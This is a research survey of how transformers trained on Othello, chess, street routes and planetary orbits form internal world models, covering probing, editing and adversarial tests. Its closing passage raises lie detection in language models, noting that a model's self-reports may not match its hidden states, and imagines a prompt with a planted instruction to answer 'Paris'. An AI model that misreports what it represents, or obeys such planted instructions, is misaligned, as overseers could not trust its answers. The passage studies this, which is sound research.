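Most of this work uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. When neither player can move, the player with more discs wins.

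Move lists are a clean test of whether a model represents the board internally, because the moves determine the position exactly but never show it. The model receives tokens such as "C5" and "E6", with nothing to indicate that C5 is next to D5, or that there is a board at all. Researchers can work out the true position after every move and compare it with the model's hidden states. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this reason, but tested the models' predictions rather than their hidden states.

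### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights, to predict the next move in Othello. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

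Memorizing games can't explain why the model so rarely predicts illegal moves. Li and colleagues trained another version on random games, leaving out the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

For each square, the researchers then trained a probe to read from the latest hidden state whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer of the network, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. Such a probe might be working out the board itself instead of reading it from the network, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on the untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

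To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues edited the board in the model's hidden state. They picked one square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and used gradient descent to adjust the hidden state until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers can still draw on information about the original board from earlier tokens. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions and counted the moves that were wrongly included or left out.

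The edit reduced the average number of errors in predicting the new board's legal moves from 2.68 to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, where the edited boards could never arise in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model therefore wasn't just recalling what usually follows a familiar position.

Editing one square at a time also showed which squares a prediction depended on. In the version trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect of a model that predicts good moves as well as legal ones.

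### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they labelled discs "black" or "white". The failure had suggested that the board had a complicated, nonlinear code. When they instead labelled discs "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours", the best linear probe was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

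The square D5 illustrates the difference. Rows have letters and columns have numbers. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with E6, which traps the black disc on E5 and turns it white but leaves D5 black.

| After the move | Disc on D5 | Player to move | Relative label of D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
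| Black plays C5 | Black | White | Yours |
| White plays E6 | Black | Black | Mine |

The disc on D5 stays black, but its label changes from "yours" to "mine" when the turn passes from white to black. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when the product mt is 1 and white when it is −1. For D5, (m, t) goes from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), so the product stays at 1. For a white disc, (m, t) would go from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and the product would stay at −1.

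Suppose the hidden state contains m and t but not their product. A linear probe computes am + bt + k for some constants a, b and k. Its two outputs for the black disc sum to 2k, as do its two outputs for the white disc, so it can't give a positive number in both black cases and a negative number in both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

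The relative labels also suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attended only to the opponent's.

The linear code made editing much simpler. Adding the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden state at every layer reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as gradient descent had. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

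A transformer with eight layers can't replay a 60-move game one move per layer, so it must compute the board some other way. Identifying occupied squares is easy, because a square is occupied if its token has appeared in the list of moves. Probes could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention block. Under the definition of a world model that Li and colleagues proposed later, this part doesn't count as learned, because a linear function of the input could do the same. Tracking which player owns each disc is harder, because a disc may change colour many times. Nanda and colleagues found that the hidden states also encode which discs the latest move flipped, and that changing this encoding changes the model's predictions, but they did not work out the whole procedure.

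The model's internal representation of the board does not explain every prediction. In the second half of the game, the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule might be enough. Yet editing the internal board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The model seems to use both its internal board and shortcuts.

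### Checking the Othello result

A high probe score would be less impressive if simple facts about the moves could predict most of the board. Garg tested this with a summary of which player placed each disc and when, using the floor-and-ceiling method described in the section on places and dates. The summary ignores flips, so it represents the board as if discs never changed colour. The ceiling here is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

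| Probe | Labels | Floor | Accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers 92% of what the simple summary leaves unexplained, so the hidden states must reflect the flips. The linear probe for black and white does worse than the summary, so its score is no evidence that the hidden states represent a board. The nonlinear probe's result is modest, probably because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the earlier studies used. Li and colleagues' original nonlinear probe, with 1.7% error, would recover roughly 90% on the same scale.

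Othello-GPT is one small model, so Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Once trained on all the random games, every model gave an illegal move as its top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from.

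Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map that would turn one model's hidden states into another's. After mapping, the average cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.97, depending on the pair of models, the games and the method. They take this as stronger evidence for a shared model of the board than probes can provide. That seems too strong, because the models in this comparison, trained on only 20,000 random games, still predicted illegal moves 27–38% of the time. Their hidden states could also be similar because they encode the same recent moves, whether or not they encode the board.

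Other researchers have studied how the model gets from the board to a legal move. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each MLP neuron to predict the neuron's activity from the state of the squares, the latest move and the latest flips. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule might be that a neuron is active if one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine". This is one of the patterns that make a move to the empty square legal.

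They then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell by 0.062 on average when this pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when another pattern did. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.8% of the second. The neurons contribute to the rules that their trees describe, but switching them off usually did not eliminate the move, so other parts of the model must contribute too. Othello-GPT appears to have many separate rules for particular lines on the board instead of one general rule for trapping discs. These rules still use the state of the board as input, so they are compatible with a world model, if that means a representation of the current state.

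*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which is a stricter test than checking its top choice. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes on the hidden states could also classify whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. Cao and colleagues have not tested whether the model uses this information.

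The model trained on championship games is much more fragile than the one trained on random games, according to a study by Vafa and others that Cao and colleagues cite. When two different openings led to the same board, the championship model could accept a move after one and reject it after the other. When Vafa's team replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems, so what the training games cover matters as much as the rules behind them.

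### Several sets of rules in one model

Othello-GPT has to represent only one game, while a language model learns from text about many situations with different rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models of the same size as Othello-GPT on two games at once. They used ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and three variants:

- **NoMidFlip** has the same rule for legal moves, but only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. If a move traps three discs in a row, the middle one stays as it was.
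- **DelFlank** starts from a different position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs from the board.
- **Iago** is Classic with the tokens scrambled, so that each square has a different name.

Each mixed model was trained on two types of game, with 20 million random games of each type and no labels to tell them apart. All the mixed models predicted legal moves almost as well as models trained on one type.

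Chawla and colleagues trained separate "mine", "yours" and "empty" probes for each game and compared the directions that the probes had found in the mixed models. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the directions were almost the same in the early and late layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. For Classic and DelFlank, it was about 0.67. Rotating one whole set of directions to match the other raised this to over 0.90 in most layers. (A rotation can make even random directions fairly similar, with a score of about 0.68, so only the amount above that is informative.)

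For Classic and Iago, the similarity was 0.03 before rotation and 0.98 after it, so the model had learned the same arrangement in two orientations. To check that this wasn't just a property of the probes, Chawla and colleagues estimated a single rotation from the full hidden states. When they gave the model a Classic game and applied this rotation to its hidden states at one layer, it predicted the matching Iago moves almost perfectly. This worked at every layer except the last.

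Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these similar directions in the same way, by steering it in one game with another game's probe. While the model processed a DelFlank game, for example, they added the Classic probe's vector for a changed square to the hidden states at all eight layers. They then counted errors against the legal moves on the altered DelFlank board. The Classic vector worked nearly as well as DelFlank's own, and the same was true for Classic and NoMidFlip. The DelFlank result is more informative, because the NoMidFlip and Classic probes were so similar that swapping them could hardly have made much difference.

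Sharing the board representation is a problem when the rules conflict, because many sequences of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. The model then has to divide its predictions between the two. Chawla and colleagues found that the two games' directions differed most for the squares most likely to differ between the boards. A linear probe identified the game being played with about 90% accuracy from layer 5 onwards, but in earlier layers it did no better than a probe given only the moves.

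They traced this estimate to a small part of the model. The MLP in layer 4 is most active on squares where the two boards disagree, and one attention head in layer 5 passes the result on. On ambiguous games, the model gave moves legal only in Classic 48% of the probability that it assigned to moves legal in just one of the games. Steering these components raised that share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

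Results differed for Classic and DelFlank, whose games diverge quickly. Only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal in Classic after ten moves. When a long move sequence was legal in both, the model treated it as Classic, and its DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. Steering at layer 2 raised this to 77%, while steering at layer 5 had essentially no effect on the predicted moves. The model therefore seems to settle on one game early if the other is very unlikely, and to keep representing both if they are hard to tell apart.

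The experiments cover only equal mixtures of two games, and each model comes from a single training run. They show that a transformer can reuse one representation for overlapping worlds, but not how it would divide its space among thousands of them.

### Chess

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a model trained on games between people could also form an internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues' championship model had given poor results, possibly because it was trained on so few games. Karvonen used 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, more than 100 times as many, and trained models with 8 and 16 layers to predict each game record one character at a time.

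The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn. Linear probes, with pieces again labeled relative to the player to move, identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes on an untrained network.

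For the edit, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the hidden states, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 92%. The unedited model's moves were illegal mostly because it kept moving the missing piece.

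An edit could achieve some of this just by discouraging pawn moves. Better evidence is that the share of moves legal on the original board fell from 99.9% to 85.4% after the edit. In some of the new errors, another piece, such as a queen, moved onto the pawn's square as if it were empty. The edit also had side effects because it made the positions of the other pawns less distinct.

The hidden states also contained information about the players' skill. A probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Adding a vector for high skill barely helped in normal games, but when games began with 20 random moves, it raised the larger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Without the vector, the model may have been predicting the moves of weak players after such an opening.

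### Searching for illegal moves

A model can make legal moves in almost every ordinary game and still have gaps in its representation of the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for these gaps in 24 chess models with 86 million weights each, which differed in their training games and training method. The best models, trained on millions of games, made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

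In each test, the attacker plays white and the model plays black, always choosing its most likely move. The attacker may make only legal moves, and succeeds if the model replies with an illegal one. The most effective attacker tries every legal move and plays the one after which the model assigns the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Other attackers choose moves at random, play the move to which the model assigns the highest probability for white, or try to make a linear board probe as inaccurate as possible.

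The table shows the share of games in which each attacker succeeded against two models trained with ordinary next-token prediction. Each game began with ten moves from the model's training data, except those in the last column, which began with 60 random legal moves.

| How white chooses its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
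| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Model's most likely legal move | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| To mislead the board probe | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |

None of the 24 models followed the rules reliably, and for most of them at least one attacker succeeded in nearly every game. Small error rates adding up over a game can't explain an attacker's 97% success rate, because a model that makes 99.75% legal moves would make at least one illegal move in only about 16% of games if it had to move 70 times. Some failures also occurred after games went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data, when many of the models suddenly became unreliable.

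The model trained on human games looked much more robust until it was given unfamiliar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it tends to play moves that return the game to positions like those in its training data, which hides what it hasn't learned.

They also conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of the models' predictions. The attacker that misled the board probe was often less effective than random moves. When it did provoke an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the probed board too. In the model trained on human games, only 19% of these moves were legal on the probed board. Training the model and the probe together also did little to prevent illegal moves. The changes to the hidden state that would most affect the probe were almost at right angles to those that would most affect the next move.

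The apparent conflict with Karvonen's edits may arise because Balogh and Jelasity applied their probes to the last layer, where the model has finished using the board and only the output head remains. Right angles are unsurprising there, especially in a space with 768 dimensions, where most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles. Karvonen's board probes were most accurate well before the last layer, and the successful Othello edits also changed earlier layers. A board could strongly influence the prediction in the middle of the model and have little effect by the end.

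If a probe decodes the board correctly but the model still predicts an illegal move, the model is either applying the rules incorrectly or relying on something other than the board. Nanda and colleagues' evidence of shortcuts in late Othello positions makes the second explanation plausible. Editing the model's internal representation of the board can change a prediction, but this doesn't show that the board determines every prediction.

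### From games to text

Othello-GPT shows that training a model to predict the next token can produce an internal state that nobody labelled, and that the model can use this state to make its predictions. The way a language model was trained is therefore not enough to rule out its having a world model.

Board games are an unusually favourable case for learning a world model, so these results don't show whether a particular language model has one. The rules never change, the moves contain everything needed to work out the board, and the model is trained on millions of examples from a single small world. Ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes, and some of it is false. Like championship games, and unlike random ones, it also covers a narrow selection of what could happen. If a model trained on 16 million chess games has gaps that a random opening can expose, we should expect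 larger gaps in what models learn about most subjects from text.

The training task also affects whether a model uses what it represents. A model that predicts Othello moves needs the board state at nearly every step, so training rewards using it. Language models given a walk on a grid had a good map of the grid in their hidden states but often failed to use it to answer questions, perhaps because little in their training had required that.

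A board position also differs from a stored fact. The model computes the position afresh from each list of moves, while its weights contain the layout and the rules. Computing the position is more like tracking who lives where in a story than remembering the capital of Italy, so the Othello results provide little evidence about how models store triples.

The lesson about labels applies more directly to language models. For a year, the best evidence suggested that Othello-GPT did not represent the board linearly, because researchers had probed for black and white pieces. A linear probe may likewise fail on a language model because its labels follow a human category when the model uses a related one. This is harder to check in language models, because researchers usually have no complete list of the true states to compare with the hidden states. Li and colleagues suggested starting with language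 models whose training text included game records along with other text, since researchers would still know the true board.

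## Models trained on street routes and planetary orbits

On a street map, as in a board game, researchers can work out the true state after every move. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, yet they concluded that the models had not learned the street map. In September 2026, a second group looked inside one of these models and found an accurate map.

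### Routes through Manhattan

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence names a starting point and a destination, then lists moves, each in one of eight compass directions, such as "N" or "SW". It doesn't name the intersections along the way, so the model has to keep track of its position.

Vafa and colleagues trained models on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. All the models did well by the usual measures. They produced valid routes 96–99% of the time, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

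However, legal moves can be weak evidence that a model represents the board. In a version of Connect Four where two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, a move is illegal only if the chosen column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, although it represents nothing about the board.

Vafa and colleagues based a better test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules. If two states are different, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference. Their test therefore compares longer continuations.

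Their compression test uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then checked whether the model gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the second. The pair failed if any move did not meet this threshold. A companion test, distinction, uses two different situations and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

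The detour test sometimes replaced the model's chosen move with another legal one and checked whether the model still completed a valid route. The last column below gives the share of valid routes when the test replaced 10% of moves at random.

| Training routes | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
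| Altered shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model was by far the best, but even it failed the compression test half the time. It would have scored 100% on a test that covered only the next move. When the researchers made the detours harsher by replacing 75% of its moves with the legal move it assigned the lowest probability, only 51% of its routes were valid.

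They also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes, using real streets wherever possible and adding a false street when a route contained an illegal move. For the random-walk model, the map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, which gave a map much closer to the real one. This rules out scattered random mistakes as the explanation, but the model could still have the right map and track its position incorrectly, because it could then make moves that are legal at some other intersection.

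### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and hidden states with 1,600 dimensions. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states that the model produced there and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave them one vector per intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the current position at least 90% of the time by comparing new hidden states at layer 18 with these averages.

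They then tested whether the model uses these vectors by editing them, much as others had edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the vector for its true position and added the vector for another intersection that was one move from the destination in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the vectors of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked in more than half the cases for 94% of intersections.

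To represent a street map, a model must represent both the intersections and how the streets connect them. Beckmann and colleagues tested for the connections by adding an intersection's vector to an otherwise averaged prompt, giving the model a legal move, and measuring which intersection's vector grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes also predicted the next intersection correctly 89.2% of the time when starting from intersections absent from their training data.

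The evidence for streets is somewhat weaker than the evidence for intersections. The probes don't show that the model uses the connections, and the steering test can be erratic. In a smaller model, the steering score fell later in training while the probes' accuracy rose. A low steering score is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent the streets, though a high score is good evidence that it does.

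The model also updates its position from earlier estimates instead of replaying the whole route. When Beckmann and colleagues removed position information from earlier hidden states, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping just the last six positions brought it back to 91.7%. Removing information about earlier moves had almost no effect.

The model chooses among legal moves using a "goal compass", a circular arrangement in its hidden states that encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi travelled that way over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. Removing the compass cut the share of distant destinations the model reached from 94% to 23%, but over 99% of its moves were still legal. The model therefore has separate mechanisms for following streets and for heading towards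 a destination.

### How the model loses its place

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to superposition, in which many features share few dimensions, rather than to a poor map. The 4,516 intersection vectors have 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions. On average, each vector is 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour, so a signal for one intersection partly activates others.

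A simplified calculation shows why less noise is needed to cause an error when the position signal is weak. At 48 degrees, the neighbour gets about 67% of the true intersection's score. If the signal has a strength of 500, the neighbour scores 335, and noise has to add 165 to close the gap. If the strength falls to 170, the neighbour scores 114, and the gap is only 56. For an almost unrelated vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.08, the gap falls from 460 to 156. Moderate weakness therefore tends to make the model confuse similar vectors, while severe weakness can make it confuse the true intersection with almost any other.

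Confusing intersections with similar vectors often does no harm, because these intersections tend to have the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the vector was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. If the taxi can go north or east, and the model mistakes its position for another intersection with the same two options, its next move will still be legal. The recent positions can then help the model recover. In the test routes, it recovered within five moves after 68% of slips.

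Other errors were more serious. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the most active intersection was a wrong one that shared few legal moves with the true one. In 29%, the position signal was so weak that the most active intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one. In another 24%, the true intersection was still the most active, but others added enough to the output to produce an illegal move. Most of the rest occurred when a signal to stop the route was active and the position signal was unusually noisy.

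The position signal was weakest when the model had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary routes met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in routes like those used to reconstruct the map. Yet 57% of the illegal moves occurred in these states. Replacing a nearby destination with a distant one, without changing the route so far, also weakened the signal in 87% of cases.

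### Repairing the position signal

If the model has a good map but loses its place, telling it where it is should help. Beckmann and colleagues did this by adding the true intersection's vector at layer 11 after every move. (Their own run of the harsh detour test gave a better starting score than the original 51%.)

| Test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
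| Detour routes completed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair removed most of the illegal moves on ordinary test routes, which is strong evidence that the model's map was still usable. But most of the detour and compression failures remained. Some of these may come from stopping in the wrong place, and the repair may not fully restore the signal. Poor position tracking clearly contributes to the failed tests, but the repair doesn't show that it is the only cause.

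Another problem with the compression test is that a model can fail it even when its hidden states correctly identify the current intersection. In 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed, the hidden states correctly identified the intersection where both routes ended. The errors appeared later in the continuations. Beckmann and colleagues then changed only the destination in 60 pairs of routes. The score was 0.98 when the destination was at most four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away, although the model almost always had the right starting position.

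The scoring is also strict. If each of the 30 continuations had an independent 2% chance of failing, 45% of pairs would fail. But a bad model can still score well if its wrong moves are consistent. Early in training, one model scored 0.40 even though only 1.8% of its routes stayed on the map. The distinction test is meant to catch models that treat different situations alike. A model that followed the map perfectly would pass at any distance, so the failures are real, though the test doesn't show what causes them.

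### Which routes teach a map

The defence of the taxi model applies only to the model trained on random walks. In the two models trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% and 17% of intersections by the same method, and street probes were right 24% and 12% of the time. But those models had a working goal compass, so their impressive routes seem to rely on a sense of direction and a much less accurate map than the random-walk model's.

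The difference seems to depend more on the variety of the training data than on the amount, as with Othello. The model trained on altered shortest paths had the lowest compression score, even though it was as large as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total. On the same compression test, the Othello model trained on random games scored 0.98 and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

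Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in small models that had to learn a new 4-by-4 grid from each prompt. They erased the hidden states of the direction words at different layers. In the model trained on random walks, erasing them in the early layers ruined performance on longer loops, but erasing them from layer 8 onwards had no effect, so by then the model had stored its position elsewhere. Models trained to find shortest paths relied on the direction words throughout. The random-walk model also grouped squares by their available moves in its last layers, as the taxi model did with intersections.

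Changing the training objective has helped less so far. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict their own next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They proved that a model that does both this and next-token prediction perfectly must hold in its current hidden state everything about the past that it needs to predict the future. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi models of the same size, this objective raised the accuracy of the street probes from 82% to 95% and more than halved the rate of slips, but success on detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

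In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on shortest paths to predict several moves ahead, and tied these predictions to later hidden states. Compression rose from 0.108 to 0.143, still far below the random-walk model's 0.50.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that also applies beyond orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

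The researchers tested what the model had learned with a method they call an inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes the model on a small new task and examines how it generalizes. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit its data. Although the method is called a probe, it doesn't read the model's hidden states.

The test is simplest in Othello. The researchers assigned each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled move lists, and examined its predictions for other move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same prediction for any two move lists that lead to the same position, and should often give different predictions for different positions. For orbits, the state is the masses, relative positions and velocities, and the researchers compared the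 model with a reference system given this state directly. The orbit model's predictions did not follow the state, and were often different for similar states and similar for different ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the orbit model to predict gravitational force. Its predictions were poor even for our own solar system. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and one was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time for the reference system.

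Accurate orbits are compatible with this failure because a model can predict the next position without computing a force. For short time steps, Newton's law gives approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − Δt² GM rᵢ / ‖rᵢ‖³

where rᵢ is the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and Δt is the time step. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. But a model that has seen enough of an orbit could instead fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve.

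The test also requires information that an orbit alone doesn't reveal, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, which hardly affects its path. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data and by rescaling the forces in the test on our solar system, so missing masses alone don't explain the failure.

The Othello results show a limit of the inductive bias probe. The pretrained transformer did no better on it than an untrained one, although editing the board state represented inside a similar model changes its moves as predicted. When the researchers fine-tuned both models to report whether black or white had more discs, the pretrained model was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so pretraining had taught the model something useful about the board. The probe measures which rule a model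 tends to use when it has few examples, and a model may contain information that it doesn't use in that situation.

### A reply with ellipses and forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit model failed to learn Newton's law but blame its design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own embedding, with no information about which bins were neighbours. A linear map from the trained embeddings to the coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues call this poor representation of position a "deal breaker" for learning the law. That is probably too strong, because the model could hardly have predicted positions so accurately without representing them precisely in some form.

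In their own simpler simulations, they gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers, with some noise added during training so that the models learned to cope with their own errors. What the models represented then depended on how much of the orbit they could see:

| Positions the model can see | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

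This pattern follows from the equation above. A model that computes the force needs only two positions to find the next one. With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse, which is more robust to noise. The models that saw more of the orbit made better long-range predictions.

The experiment shows that a transformer can represent Newton's force, but the task was easier than in the original study. Every star in Liu and colleagues' simulations had the same mass, while the original study's stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. A model limited to two positions can't infer the star's mass, so it would not have enough information to determine the force in the original setting. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not test whether the models used their representation of the force or could apply it to a new task.

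### Facts and definitions

Beckmann and colleagues mostly agree with the 2024 study about the taxi model measurements. They got nearly the same compression score, and their analysis supports the study's conclusion about the models trained on shortest paths. They disagree with the study about what the random-walk model's failures imply. The study inferred from that model's routes that the model's map was incoherent, but the decoding and editing results are strong evidence against that inference.

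Much of the remaining dispute is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues say that a model has recovered a world only if it can produce every legal sequence and no others. The random-walk model fails that test regardless of its internal representations. It meets the definition proposed by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, under which an approximate internal state that affects the output can be enough. Beckmann and colleagues prefer to ask which abilities a model has, such as representing streets, tracking its position and heading for a goal, and how reliably those abilities work together.

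Both sides also found that models group states by their legal next moves. In the 2025 study, Othello models fine-tuned to draw the board often drew a wrong position that had the same legal moves as the correct one. Vafa and colleagues see this as a sign that a model recovers only enough of the world to predict the next token. The taxi model groups states this way but also has a separate vector for each intersection, and the grouping can limit the damage from errors.

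Neither kind of test can replace the other. An illegal turn might come from a bad map, losing track of position or failing to apply the rules, and it's often impossible to tell which from behaviour alone. A model can also score well on internal tests but use its map unreliably. A smaller random-walk model, trained for longer, scored about the same as the large one on decoding intersections and lower on the editing test, yet it made errors about a third as often and completed more detours. This problem is milder than the one with grids in prompts, where models had a good map but mostly failed to use it.

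The orbit dispute leaves more factual questions open. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their Newtonian model, so it isn't known whether a model that represents the force almost perfectly would also use it when learning something new. Whether a model that fits ellipses has a world model depends partly on how "world model" is defined, since an ellipse and a force both describe the same orbit. The difference would matter in practice for cases that ellipses don't describe, such as a planet pulled by two stars.

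## Reading what a model holds to be true

The taxi model could make an illegal turn even though its hidden states contained a good map. A language model might likewise give a false answer while its hidden states contain the true one. If an observer could read the true answer from the hidden states, a safety assessment would not have to rely on the model's self-reports. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann list unreliable self-reports among the obstacles to measuring a model's beliefs, and argue that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

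Whether a method reads what a model holds to be true depends on what counts as a belief. Suppose a prompt contains a story in which England has moved its capital to Oslo, and a planted instruction to answer "Paris" to any question about capitals. A model could associate England with London, represent Oslo as the capital in the story, and answer "Paris" because of the instruction. A method that reads "London" from the hidden states has found an association, but this doesn't show how the model represents the story or what it will output.

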